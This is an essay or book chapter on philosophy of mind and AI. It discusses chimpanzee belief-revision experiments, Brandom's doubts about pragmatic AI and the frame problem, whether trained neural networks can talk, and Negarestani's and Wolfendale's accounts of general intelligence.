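In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose a cup and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The animals accepted it more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. In further experiments, they adjusted their choices when they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen. Jones and Call conclude that language isn't necessary for solving a disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B").

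José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), explains how an animal could reason by exclusion without the concept "not". Negation turns a whole thought, such as "the food is in the left cup", into its denial. An ape could instead use pairs of contraries, such as present and absent. If it expects food to be present on the right whenever food is absent on the left, it can conclude that the food is on the right when it finds the left cup empty.

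Elisabeth Camp's "Thinking with Maps" (2007) suggests another form such thoughts could take. When someone corrects the position of a café on a map, she also corrects its distance from the station, the park and everything else shown, without going through a series of sentences. An ape might similarly mark two possible places for the food and remove one. But ordinary maps are poor at representing some thoughts, such as the thought that somebody in the town owns a goat. Camp accepts such limits but doesn't think they prevent a creature that uses maps from thinking.

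A linguistic rationalist can concede that apes find food by exclusion and still deny that they think in sentences. It is harder to deny that apes are sensitive to the way one possibility rules out another. This is awkward for Brandom, because he explains concepts partly in terms of incompatibility. He has to say that the ape only acts as if the two possibilities were incompatible, since it doesn't treat anyone as committed to either of them.

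### Weighing one clue against another

Call's apes had no conflicting evidence to compare. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a clue that food was in one box, let them choose, and then gave them another clue and a second choice. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 animals:

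| Experiment | Clues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rattle from one box (weak) and a view into the other through glass (strong) | Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the strong clue came second |
| 2 | Traces of food behind one box (weak) and a rattle from the other (strong) | The same |
| 3 | A strong clue, a weak clue and a box with no clue; the experimenters then removed the box with the strong clue | They mostly chose the box with the weak clue |
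| 4 | The same rattle again, or the sound of a second piece of food dropping in | They changed their choice more often after the new sound |
| 5 | A discovery that undermined the first clue, or one that didn't | They changed their choice more often when the discovery undermined the clue |

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to cover some of the same experiments, reports that with 15 chimpanzees, the order of the clues made a clear difference both when sight competed with sound (χ² = 14.03, p < 0.001) and in the second experiment (χ² = 20.52, p < 0.001).

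Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the procedure, in which a rattle was the weaker clue in the first experiment and the stronger one in the second. The chimpanzees therefore weren't just trusting their eyes over their ears. They could still have followed a fixed ranking that put seeing food first, hearing it second and seeing traces of it third.

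The fifth experiment is hard to explain by any fixed ranking. A chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The conference abstract reports that 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the stone (χ² = 16.27, p below 0.001). They also switched more often when the food they had seen through blurry glass could have been a picture of an apple. The stone only removes a reason for thinking that the food is in the first box, without showing that it is in the other.

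### Evidence and answerability

Linguistic rationalists and their critics often talk past each other because they have different abilities in mind:

- Responding to evidence means changing one's belief or choice when relevant information arrives. *Nonverbal Rationality* gives the example of giving up the belief that there are apples in the cupboard on seeing that there are none, which requires no thought about evidence.
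- Responding to evidence *as* evidence means taking account of whether, and how strongly, it supports what one believes.
- Being answerable means that others can ask for one's reasons and hold one to them.

Call's experiments show that apes respond to evidence, including the absence of a sound. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh evidence. If they are right, the experiments count against Bermúdez as well as Davidson, because Bermúdez thinks that a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts.

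But a creature could also pass the stone test by reasoning only about boxes, stones and food. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, the first box has a one in ten chance of containing a stone wherever the food is, and it rattles if it contains either. Then:

P(food in the first box | rattle) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

P(food in the first box | rattle and stone) = 0.5

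A program that did this sum would stop preferring the first box as soon as it received the information about the stone, without representing the rattle as a reason for anything. The experiments make it plausible, but don't prove, that chimpanzees respond to evidence as evidence. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, a researcher who wasn't involved, says that the animals do seem to reflect, but he is agnostic about what their reflection contains.

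Children don't seem to gain this ability as soon as they learn to talk. *Nonverbal Rationality* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs did not respond selectively to unreliability. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes the set-up, in which one person always indicated where the reward was and another was right only half the time. This test was different from the one with the stone, and perhaps harder, so the results don't show that chimpanzees reason better than toddlers.

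None of these experiments tests answerability. The closest is in the conference abstract, where a chimpanzee saw a competitor make the opposite choice. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (p = 0.043, much weaker support than for the stone). They used the competitor's choice as evidence, without asking the competitor to justify it. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "We give and ask for reasons."

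Brandom can therefore accept all the results. Davidson can't as easily, because he denies that animals have beliefs, and the most natural explanation of why the stone matters and the leaf doesn't appeals to belief. Brandom's difficulty is that answerability now looks like an addition to reasoning that was already there. He can reserve the word "reason" for creatures that answer to one another, but then he needs another name for the chimpanzee's response to the stone.

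### A planner that uses no language

Hurley denies that a thermostat acts for reasons, because nothing about it distinguishes pursuing one target badly from pursuing another. She thinks richer forms of control can help to make this distinction, and one of her examples is a system that simulates possible actions before it acts. A warehouse robot might do this by simulating several routes on a map and taking the quickest. It would have to keep track of whether it was simulating, since it would hit a shelf if it confused a simulated turn with a real one. Hurley thinks such a system also needs a function, of the kind that evolution gives to animals. The robot would have to get one from its training or its engineers.

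If it does, Hurley's account lets us say that the robot reasons about routes. It responds to evidence when it abandons a route because a sensor detects boxes in the aisle. If it returns to that route on learning that the sensor is faulty, it does much the same as the chimpanzees did with the stone. Davidson would deny that it reasons at all unless it had the concept of a belief, and Brandom would deny it because the robot undertakes no commitments.

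The robot reasons differently from a warehouse worker, not simply less, since it may compare more routes than she can and make fewer mistakes. It reasons without claims, and only within its map. If a colleague tells the worker that the customer has cancelled the order, she can see that no route is worth taking, or ask him how he knows. The robot can do neither, and will keep looking for the quickest route until an engineer gives it some way to register a cancellation.

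## Brandom's argument about whether a program could reason

The warehouse robot can compare routes and recover from a false alarm, but it can't tell a colleague why it took the longer aisle. Its engineers could add more abilities, such as recognising faces or remembering past deliveries. In the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom asks whether a program could combine abilities like these into the ability to talk. He doubts it, because he thinks talking depends on being able to ignore things that only a talker could think about.

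### Building one ability from others

Suppose a girl can multiply and subtract but has never heard of division. Her teacher can still get her to divide 851 by 23:

1. Find the largest multiple of 23 that is no more than 85. It is 3 × 23 = 69, so write 3.
2. Subtract 69 from 85, which leaves 16, and bring down the 1 to make 161.
3. Find the largest multiple of 23 that is no more than 161. It is 7 × 23 = 161, so write 7.
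4. Subtract again. Nothing is left, so the answer is 37.

Long division is Brandom's example of an ability that an algorithm can put together from simpler ones. A student needs to multiply, compare numbers and follow instructions such as "if the result is too big, try a smaller number", but she doesn't need to know how to divide already. Breaking a complex ability down in this way is called algorithmic decomposition. The simpler abilities are primitive only in relation to the complex one, since multiplication could itself be broken down into repeated addition.

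Brandom restates the central thesis of AI in these terms and calls his version "pragmatic AI". It claims that some set of abilities meets two conditions:

1. An algorithm can combine them into the ability to take part in an autonomous discursive practice, which is one that people could engage in even if they engaged in no other.
2. Something that takes part in no such practice could have each of them.

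The second condition rules out programs that presuppose the ability they are meant to explain. A program with the instruction "now say something sensible" might meet the first condition, but following that instruction already requires the ability to talk.

Brandom uses the Turing test only to define success, whereas pragmatic AI is a claim about how success could be achieved. He can therefore accept the test and still doubt pragmatic AI. If a machine passed the test, he would have to count it as a thinker, even if nobody could explain how it passed.

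Many arguments about AI have instead concerned whether manipulating symbols could ever amount to thinking. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching characters, without understanding Chinese. Brandom thinks both critics and defenders of AI were wrong to focus on symbols. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como Metavocabulário Pragmático em Robert Brandom*, quote his complaint that the defenders held their thesis "hostage" to the idea that intelligence is purely symbolic. The primitive abilities could also include turning towards a sound or picking out ripe tomatoes, so a robot with cameras and arms is as good a candidate as a program that only exchanges text.

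Brandom also doesn't think a machine has to feel anything to reason. In an interview recorded in July 2018 and published in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019), he rejected Searle's view that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense, and said he saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't be a discursive creature. The computer would have to keep score as human speakers do, and his doubts about pragmatic AI concern one ability he thinks this requires.

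### Fridgeons and the frame problem

A woman about to walk across her kitchen believes that the floor will hold her. Someone in another house turns on a fridge. This gives her no reason to reconsider her belief, but it is surprisingly hard to explain how she avoids reconsidering it.

The fridge belongs to Jerry Fodor, who used it in 1987 to define a new property:

x is a fridgeon at time t if and only if x is a particle at t and Fodor's fridge is on at t

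When Fodor turns on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, including those in the woman's floor. She can almost always ignore this, but she can't adopt a rule that fridgeons never matter, because if a builder had connected a trapdoor in her kitchen to Fodor's fridge, whether the floor held her would depend on whether its particles were fridgeons.

Brandom's argument runs roughly as follows:

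1. Anyone who can talk treats some claims as reasons for others, so she must be able to update her beliefs when she learns something new.
2. Further information can defeat most inferences, as with the struck match, so any new belief could in principle affect any other. Nobody can check them all, so a talker must ignore most of what she could consider.
3. Language lets her define new properties without limit, and each of them would matter in some possible situation. There is therefore no limit to what she must be able to ignore.
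4. She can ignore only what she could attend to, and only a talker could attend to most of these properties.
5. Only a talker, then, has the ability to ignore them.
6. Any algorithm for talking would need this ability as one of its primitives, so it would break the second condition.

The fourth step depends on the difference between ignoring something and being unaware of it. A bored student ignores the lecture, but a dog in the same room doesn't, because it could never have followed the lecture.

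Computer scientists call the difficulty in the second step the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969, and philosophers have since used the name for the general problem of how a system can pick out what is relevant to a task without first examining everything else. Brandom allows that there could be an algorithm for talking if the ability to ignore were among its parts, but then it would explain talking in terms of something only talkers can do. He admits that he has no "knock-down argument" against pragmatic AI, only grounds for pessimism.

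### The stalking lioness

Schaefer (2011) replies in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* that animals face much the same problem and cope with it. A lioness can usually get food by pouncing on a young mammal, but not if it is an elephant calf with its parents nearby. New information can therefore defeat her strategies, as it can defeat inferences, and almost anything she perceives could turn out to matter.

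Schaefer also thinks there is no fixed limit on what an animal could take into account, because animals can combine what they do and perceive in new ways. A pet dog can learn that it mustn't lie on the bed, that nobody will punish it while its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back.

A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider spinning around three times, or whether the pebble beside her paw is smaller than the zebra. She could attend to spinning, and would if a circus captured her and fed her only when she spun. Schaefer compares her to someone who never thinks about fridgeons until he has to learn about them for a philosophy exam.

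His reply targets the fifth step. He accepts that the lioness can't think about fridgeons, but he argues that she has the same kind of ability to ignore things and uses it on different things. This is partly convincing, since she clearly ignores irrelevant options without language. It is less clear that her ability would be enough for a speaker. Evolution and experience have prepared the lioness for the kinds of thing that tend to matter to her, but a speaker can learn a new word for a property that none of her ancestors ever considered and soon know that it has nothing to do with her floor.

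The sixth step is weaker. Schaefer asks why ignoring has to be a primitive ability and finds little in Brandom beyond a footnote suggesting that we have no idea how to break it down into simpler, non-linguistic abilities. He doesn't pursue the point, but it matters more than the lioness example. Only talkers can make assertions, but this doesn't refute pragmatic AI, because the thesis is that a program could build asserting out of abilities that aren't assertions. The same could be true of ignoring. To ignore fridgeons, the woman must be able to think about them, which takes language, and she must not be thinking about them, which takes no ability at all. The difficult part is thinking about them when they matter, as they would if there were a trapdoor. If a program could build that selectivity from simpler abilities, the sixth step would be false even if the first five were true.

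Schaefer suspects that the frame problem looks so hard because philosophers want speakers to have a principled reason for everything they ignore. Nobody expects this of a lioness, whose biology and conditioning determine what she notices. He thinks biology and conditioning may also determine what people notice, and that an algorithm for talking could use primitive abilities that nobody can justify.

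This fits Brandom's view that reasoning rests on trained dispositions, but people sometimes have to answer for what they ignored. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with an allergy can't excuse herself by saying she didn't think of allergies. She didn't need a principle telling her what to consider, but she should have considered allergies before anyone mentioned them. In the interview, Brandom says that speakers don't have to worry about a possible objection until someone raises it. That describes many conversations well, because other people raise the objections, but a doctor prescribing alone has no one to raise them.

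### Two friends in a bar

Programmers first tried to build this selectivity by writing rules for each type of situation. Perini-Santos and Barth show what goes wrong with an example about two colleagues, Alan and Beto, who are in a bar after work. A program has to decide whether Alan should suggest a beer. It has four rules, and a later rule overrides an earlier one:

1. If they are colleagues, Alan may suggest a beer.
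2. If Alan is going back to work, he shouldn't drink.
3. If Alan is going home to rest, he may drink.
4. If Beto has had a drinking problem, Alan should neither drink nor suggest it.

These rules work until Beto, who has been sober for two months, says he is happy to have water while Alan has a beer. The programmer can add a rule for that, and another for evenings when the remaining work is easy. But she will then need rules for birthdays, for bad news and for a third colleague who may turn up, and the list has no obvious end.

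The program also has to select the right set of rules. Suppose some friends take a woman out for her birthday, and the restaurant has run out of shrimp stew, her favourite dish. If their present was the stew, they should go somewhere else, but if it was paying the bill, they can stay and order something different. A program with one set of rules for each kind of birthday would have to identify the kind before it could apply either set.

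Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that no algorithm exists for choosing the right set. Their examples support the narrower conclusion that no programmer could write out all the rules in advance. A program might still choose well by a method nobody had written down. They allow for something like this, since they accept that algorithms may guide people from one kind of situation to another even if nobody can fully specify those algorithms.

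### Elaboration by training

Brandom describes a second way to get from one ability to another, called practical elaboration by training, which doesn't require anyone to break the new ability down. A child who can draw with a crayon can learn to write this way. Her teacher shows her a letter, she copies it, he corrects her, and she tries again. After some months she can write, although he never gave her a program that built handwriting out of separate finger movements.

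Anyone who can carry out the steps of the long division will get 37, but training works only on creatures that happen to respond to correction in the right way. How well it works can depend on biology, psychology and even the individual teacher and pupil. Brandom takes the idea from the later Wittgenstein, who kept returning to the fact that people with one set of abilities can acquire another through training.

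This matters for talking because every speaker began as a baby who couldn't talk. If parents can train a child who only babbles and points until she makes claims, the ability to talk can develop from abilities that don't involve language, even if pragmatic AI is false. Engineers could then stop looking for an algorithm that builds the ability to talk out of simpler ones, and look instead for a machine that responds to training as children do. But Brandom doesn't explain how training lets children learn to ignore the right things, so he has shown where to look for an answer to the frame problem but hasn't given one.

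### Trained neural networks

Engineers now train neural networks in a way that resembles Brandom's second route. As with the hospital's X-ray network, they write the procedure that corrects the answers but don't specify what the network will learn.

On one reading, a network that learned to talk would therefore be a case of elaboration by training. Perini-Santos and Barth support this reading by pointing out that the same training procedure produces different abilities from different data. It might produce a network that finds fractures if given X-rays, or one that recognises words if given recordings of speech. The ability to find fractures isn't a rearrangement of the procedure's abilities, because so much of it comes from the X-rays. Brandom's argument against algorithmic decomposition would then not count against trained networks.

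On the other reading, a trained network is itself an algorithm. To produce an answer, it multiplies numbers by stored weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this many times. A pocket calculator, which cannot talk, could do each step. If such a network could talk, its arithmetic would meet both of Brandom's conditions, and pragmatic AI would be true. The engineers would have found the decomposition by training the network instead of working it out in advance.

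The second reading fits the conditions better, because they require only that a suitable algorithm exists, however people find it. On this reading, Brandom's argument also implies that no network that runs on ordinary arithmetic will ever be able to talk, so a single one that could would refute it. But the first reading is right that a list of billions of multiplications wouldn't tell a philosopher what someone has to do to count as talking, which is what Brandom wanted from a decomposition. Engineers could train a network that talks without being able to explain its ability.

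Both readings assume that a machine could talk if it had the right abilities. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues instead that language models only generate candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, and that human beings decide what those moves count as. If that is right, no amount of computation inside a network would meet the first condition unless people also treated the network differently.

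Perini-Santos and Barth doubt that training solves the frame problem. Their example is image-recognition networks that learned to identify elephants by skin texture, and so could fail when poor light showed only an outline. Developers can make a network give more weight to shape, but that corrects one mistake and leaves the network no better at judging what is relevant elsewhere. The example shows that training can lead a network to rely on the wrong feature, as it did with the coin and the wall, but more varied training might still produce good judgement about relevance. People also overlook things that matter. Perini-Santos and Barth extend their doubts to large language models, which they say track patterns among words but not what the words are about. A later section looks at the evidence on current models.

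Training also makes it harder to find out why a network did something. Suppose a company's network rejects a woman's job application and she asks for the reason. A human recruiter could tell her that the job needs a different degree, without knowing anything about his own brain. With a network, engineers usually have to analyse the decision afterwards, and their explanation may not match what the network did. Perini-Santos and Barth mention an analysis which found that a network used people's teeth to classify them as young adults. The analysis couldn't show whether the network responded to the colour of the teeth or the shape of the smile. Perini-Santos and Barth argue that the applicant doesn't need the whole algorithm, only the factors that affected the result, because those are what she can challenge.

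In 2018, Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that defeasible reasoning was the biggest technical obstacle to a computer that could fully take part in conversation, and that it "remains to be seen" whether neural networks are suited to it. He added that we don't understand our own ability to ignore things well enough to say. This position is milder than the argument in his book, which would count against neural networks as much as against any other algorithm. He made these remarks before large language models came into wide use.

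Brandom complained in the interview that nobody had a good formal representation of defeasible inference. The logic he later developed with Hlobil is meant to provide one. He presented it in his Pufendorf Lectures in 2025, and *Abstracts of VoR lectures* says that it works for almost any vocabulary, although its own consequence relation is monotonic. But a machine about to strike a match would still have to work out whether to check for a field, oxygen or fridgeons, and a logic that records which premises support which conclusions doesn't determine which to check.

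In the same interview, Brandom distinguished two things computers might do. A computer might join our conversations, using words that people have already made meaningful. He thought this was the easier task, and described computers as already "second-class members" of our discursive community because we rely on them to report things we can't observe ourselves. The harder task would be for a group of computers, or several programs inside one machine, to give meaning to the messages they sent each other without our help. He saw no reason in principle why either should be impossible.

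## Negarestani's and Wolfendale's designs for a general intelligence

Brandom thought it would be harder for a group of computers to give meaning to each other's messages than for one computer to join a human conversation. Negarestani takes on both tasks in a thought experiment in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He starts with a simple automaton and adds one capacity after another until it can make claims and answer for them.

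Negarestani calls the automaton a toy model. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he explains that such a model is deliberately simple so that its builder can see and replace its assumptions. It also has to accommodate theories from several fields, such as neuroscience, linguistics and computer science. He thinks earlier AI researchers mistakenly treated methods that worked in one area, such as manipulating symbols or finding statistical patterns, as theories of the whole mind.

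### Behaviours, minds and intelligence

Negarestani and Mackay discuss three levels that people often run together:

- Intelligent behaviours include recognising patterns, solving problems and directing attention. They are common in nature, and algorithms can reproduce many of them.
- A mind is a set of faculties that gives structure to what an agent encounters, so that it can understand the world and its own thoughts.
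- Intelligence is what an agent does with a mind when it works out what to think and do, and it can include changing the mind's own faculties.

The warehouse robot described earlier shows intelligent behaviour when it finds the quickest route. A worker who understands that a cancelled order makes every route pointless is using a mind. If she then asks whether the warehouse should judge its staff by speed, and proposes a better standard, she is exercising intelligence in Negarestani's sense.

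He denies that engineers could reach the third level by collecting more of the first. "Mere accumulation of formal learning algorithms cannot yield something like epistemic and objective criteria," he says. Suppose engineers put a chess program, a face recogniser and a route planner into one machine. The machine would have no way to judge that a blurred face is poor evidence about who is in the aisle. A fourth program could score the output of the others, but the engineers would then have to say what makes its scores right.

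Negarestani thinks no single specialised algorithm can manage the whole web of concepts, because concepts depend on each other, as "blue" does on "coloured". This is a good argument against relying on a collection of unconnected programs, but it doesn't rule out a further program that connects them, and Negarestani doesn't claim that it does. He thinks computation or statistics could capture conceptual activity, provided that researchers use several levels of description and different models of computation. In an earlier essay for e-flux, he describes AGI research as a programme for integrating the different dimensions of thinking. He rejects the idea that general intelligence is just a large amount of problem-solving, but he doesn't object to building it out of algorithms.

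He also predicted that AI development would stall wherever researchers inflated one successful method into a model of the mind. So far this has not held for neural networks. They now handle conversation, programming and mathematics, which are far from the narrow tasks he had in mind, and they are still improving. He could still reply that this shows how widely the method applies and leaves open whether it has reached the third level.

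### Five stages

Negarestani names his automaton Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned an artificial language. Moynihan recalls that the bonobo once asked for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire, then made himself a dessert. The table shows the automaton's progress, using the example of a ball that rolls behind a crate.

| What Negarestani adds | What Kanzi can then do | What Kanzi still lacks |
|---|---|---|
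| Sensors, memory and moving parts | React differently to different things | Any order among its sensations |
| A grasp of space and time | Keep track of one ball as it rolls behind the crate | A distinction between how things appear to it and how they are |
| Other automata, and devices for making sounds | Signal to the others and react to their signals | Signals with any meaning beyond what usually sets them off |
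| Signs related to other signs | Treat one sign as leading to another or ruling it out | Responsibility for using signs correctly |
| Claims that others can challenge | Claim that the ball is behind the crate, and defend or withdraw the claim | The range and skill of an adult speaker |

The account of how a mind grasps space and time comes from Kant, who described three ways a mind combines sensations. In apprehension, it separates simultaneous impressions by giving each a place and a time. In reproduction, it carries earlier impressions forward in memory, so a series of glimpses becomes a stable image of one thing. In recognition, it brings the glimpses under a concept, which works as a rule for what belongs together.

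Negarestani illustrates this with a Lego robot. The builder needs separate blocks that fit together, but she also needs the idea of a robot to see them as parts of one thing. Kanzi's grasp of space and time gives it only apprehension and reproduction. When the ball disappears behind the crate, Kanzi can turn towards the far side, because balls have come out there before. If no ball appears, Kanzi will react differently next time, but it can't think that it was mistaken.

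It is hard to describe this stage without crediting Kanzi with too much. If we say it sees a ball, we are using our concept of a ball, which it doesn't have. Negarestani accepts that such descriptions are only analogies, but he thinks they are harmless because later stages gradually replace them with abilities Kanzi really has. This approach is reasonable, but it makes it easy to assume a later ability in an earlier stage without noticing.

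In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, which Urbanomic published from the fifth chapter of his book, Negarestani puts the automaton Kanzi into a community of automata, each now part of the others' surroundings. He also gives them devices for making sounds, though he says another medium could work. In its most basic form, the community exists to make its members more likely to reach their goals. For example, when a ball rolls towards the group, one automaton hoots and the others move out of the way.

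An optimization-based definition can describe everything that has happened so far, since the automata cooperate because they benefit from it. The hoot is like the honeybee's dance, and nobody can ask the automaton that made it to give a reason for it.

For the next stage, Moynihan highlights Negarestani's claim that signs come to be about the world through their relations to each other, not the other way round. Suppose the automata develop separate sounds for red, green and coloured things. If an automaton only makes each sound in response to its usual cause, it has three separate habits. Once it treats the sound for red as ruling out the sound for green and leading to the sound for coloured, its sounds have some of the structure that Brandom finds in concepts. But it could still get these relations wrong without having to answer to anyone.

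### The problem of Kanzi's teachers

Kanzi then becomes what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "concept-having intelligence of low degree". It learns from adult guardians, who answer its sounds, correct them and treat it as someone learning to speak.

Negarestani himself points out the flaw in this. In the sixth chapter, he calls it a "sleight of hand" because the guardians already had concepts and a language, so "we assumed we had already constructed general intelligence". Sellars's example of the toddler raises the same problem, because the father who corrects her must already know how she ought to answer.

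Negarestani therefore goes back to ask how automata without a language could develop one together. This is the harder of Brandom's two tasks, and a complete theory of the mind has to explain how it could be done. An engineer may not need to, because people who already speak a language can bring up her machine as its guardians. For her purposes, the version with the sleight of hand would be enough if the rest of it worked.

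### How interaction could produce meaning

The missing step is from syntax (signs arranged by rules) to semantics (signs that mean something). Searle imagined a man in a room who matches Chinese characters without understanding them, and meant this example to show that syntax can never be enough for semantics.

In the seventh chapter, Negarestani writes that no amount of basic syntactic ability can generate semantic ability, but that syntax does yield meaning "when coupled with interaction". Like Brandom, he thinks meaning comes from use among speakers, so Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the mind of the man in the Chinese room.

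The room might answer that a bridge is safe, and a visitor might write back that the bridge collapsed last week. If the room then withdraws the claim, stops recommending routes over the bridge and asks how the visitor knows, its notes do much of what claims do. Searle would reply that the man could handle objections by following a longer rulebook and still understand nothing. Negarestani ascribes meaning to the exchange and the part each note plays in it, so he can accept this about the man.

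Interaction alone isn't enough for meaning. Two thermostats in one room interact, since each responds to heat that the other has switched on, but their clicks mean nothing. Negarestani limits his claim to "the right conditions", meaning the conditions that inferentialists describe, which include norms for what justifies what. His argument therefore can't be stronger than Brandom's account of where those norms come from.

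### Girard's ludics

Negarestani uses ludics, a theory that the French logician Jean-Yves Girard published in 2001, to make the idea of interaction more exact. Girard starts with two players who test each other, whereas logicians usually explain a sentence's meaning by saying what would make it true. Each player has a strategy, which Girard calls a design, and every move in it opens certain places where the other player may respond.

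Suppose Kanzi tells a guardian that the ball is behind the crate and that it is red. Simplified, the exchange might go as follows:

1. Kanzi makes its claim at place 0. This opens place 0.1, for the ball's position, and place 0.2, for its colour.
2. The guardian picks 0.1 and demands a reason.
3. Kanzi answers that it saw the ball roll there, which opens place 0.1.1.
4. The guardian has no further challenge and gives up, using a special move that Girard calls the daimon.

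The exchange converged, which means it ended with one player giving up. If the guardian had asked about the colour and Kanzi's strategy contained no answer, the exchange would have diverged. It would also have diverged if the guardian had asked for the ball's weight, because Kanzi's claim opened no place for that question.

Convergence gives Girard a way to define meaning without a dictionary or a referee. If D is a strategy, then:

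D⊥ = the set of opposing strategies with which D converges

Two strategies that pass exactly the same tests count as the same strategy. A set of strategies G represents a complete meaning, which Girard calls a behaviour, if it already contains everything that passes all the tests its members pass:

G = G⊥⊥

On this view, knowing what "the ball is behind the crate" means is knowing which challenges it is open to and which replies would answer them. This closely fits Brandom's scorekeeping and describes the two sides of a dispute more precisely than a list of commitments does.

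But an exchange can converge even when the claim is false. The guardian may give up although the ball has rolled out on the other side. Girard's definitions determine when a player has given up, but not when she should. This matters less in mathematics, where the rules of proof limit what each player can do. In a conversation about a ball, someone has to decide which challenges are fair and which answers are good enough, and ludics takes those decisions as given. It also defines a strategy by its responses to every possible test, whereas an observer of Kanzi sees only a few, so the gerrymandering problem remains.

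### A curriculum for a child machine

Negarestani turns Turing's idea of a machine that develops like a child into a curriculum that makes the pupil better at finding structure in the world and in its own thoughts and actions. Moynihan explains that the foundation of this curriculum is modal vocabulary, words such as "can", "must" and "would" that are about what is possible or necessary as well as what happens.

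A first lesson can include modal words because describing things already depends on what they express. A girl who calls a vase fragile has to understand that it would break if she dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Brandom argues in *Between Saying and Doing* that anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already has the abilities needed to use modal ones. Rules also apply to cases that may never occur, as the rule that bishops move diagonally covers games that nobody will ever play.

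A teacher might show Kanzi a lamp that has been on every evening for a year and ask what would happen if she pulled out the plug. The past evenings include no such case. If Kanzi says the lamp would go out, the teacher can ask why, and can also pull out the plug to check. A pupil that can think about what would happen can go on to think about what ought to happen, even when everyone does something else.

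The pupil could also be a human child, and parents do much of this teaching without a plan. The curriculum places each ability after the ones it depends on. Only experiments could show whether a machine would learn best in that order. A network might, for example, learn modal and descriptive words together from the same sentences.

### Why human experience is the wrong benchmark

AGI researchers commonly aim for a machine that can do whatever people can do. Negarestani accepts this aim as a minimum, but he thinks it is a mistake to extend it to the particular way people experience the world.

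He names two versions of the mistake. Hard parochialists think general intelligence differs only in degree from the clever behaviour found throughout nature. Soft parochialists see that reasoning is special, and try to build a machine with the same functions as a human mind. Negarestani thinks this second approach is necessary but insufficient, because it may copy accidental features of the human body, senses, language or culture along with the abilities that matter. For example, an intelligence needs some way to order its impressions, but it needn't order them as people do.

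His main illustration comes from physics. Suppose a glass of warm water contains a half-melted ice cube. Ludwig Boltzmann explained why the ice will keep melting by counting the possible arrangements of the molecules. Far more arrangements correspond to melted ice, so the ice will almost certainly have melted further in ten minutes. But the laws that govern the molecules work equally well in both directions of time, and so does the counting. The same reasoning therefore implies that the ice was *more* melted ten minutes ago, which anyone who watched the glass knows to be false.

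Boltzmann originally got only the first result because he assumed that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide, but did not assume the same about their velocities afterwards. Negarestani argues that Boltzmann thereby assumed the direction of time, as people experience it, in a theory that should have explained it. Boltzmann later suspected that time's single direction was an "illusion arising from our specially restricted viewpoint".

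If the sense that the present moves from past to future is a feature of human experience and not of the world, an artificial mind might not need it. The history of physics shows that even careful scientists can mistake a feature of experience for a feature of the world. It doesn't show that a mind without that feature could reason, and Negarestani himself calls the link to AGI speculative. A speaker has to be able to withdraw a claim after making it, so keeping score depends on the order of events. This supports his distinction between the order of events and the experience of a flowing present, since Kanzi would need to track that order but might not have that experience.

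He also uses the case to argue against researchers who expect statistical learning to be enough for general intelligence. He argues that statistics alone can't explain what causes what. Records of falling barometers and approaching storms don't show whether either causes the other. The argument is weaker against a system that can act, since such a system could push the barometer's needle down and find that no storm arrives.

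Brandom accepts Turing's test, but Negarestani dismisses such tests as "conservative". A machine with an unfamiliar sense of time might answer every demand for reasons and still fail to pass for a human being. But Negarestani also holds that people recognise intelligence only by analogy with their own reasoning, so he still needs some human model. He keeps the practice of reasoning from that model and regards the rest as open to change.

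### Wolfendale and autonomy

Wolfendale also aims to separate reason from the human species, in essays such as "The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens" (2019) and in his book *The Revenge of Reason*. He emphasizes freedom more than community, and understands general intelligence as autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to govern oneself by principles one accepts for reasons.

Suppose a company's software can plan routes, negotiate prices and write contracts, all to deliver as many parcels as possible. Each new skill gives it another means to that end, but it can't reason about whether the parcels are worth delivering. For Wolfendale, adding skills won't make such a system general, because generality requires the ability to question ends as well as means.

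His view of computation is also Kantian. Kant asked what any finite thinker must be able to do to have experience of objects, and tried to answer without relying on facts about brains. Similarly, a computer scientist can specify what a program must do before anyone chooses the hardware. On this reading, the *Critique of Pure Reason* is an early attempt to specify a general intelligence, and the theory of computation can help determine which processes would meet the specification.

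Moynihan credits Wolfendale with the phrase "brute-forcing intelligence". Researchers would be doing this if they relied on ever more data and computing power without addressing what makes one judgement better than another. Moynihan objects that more facts never supply a standard for judging facts.

An engineer could reasonably reply that natural selection had no theory of reasoning either, yet it produced people who reason. Negarestani answers a similar point in the conversation with Mackay by saying that the processes that gave rise to a mind don't settle what a mind is. He is right, but this limits the objection, because brute force might produce a general intelligence even if general intelligence doesn't *consist* in having enough data and computing power. Developers also supply standards during training, when they decide which outputs to reward. For Wolfendale, what matters is whether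 the trained system can examine those standards for itself.

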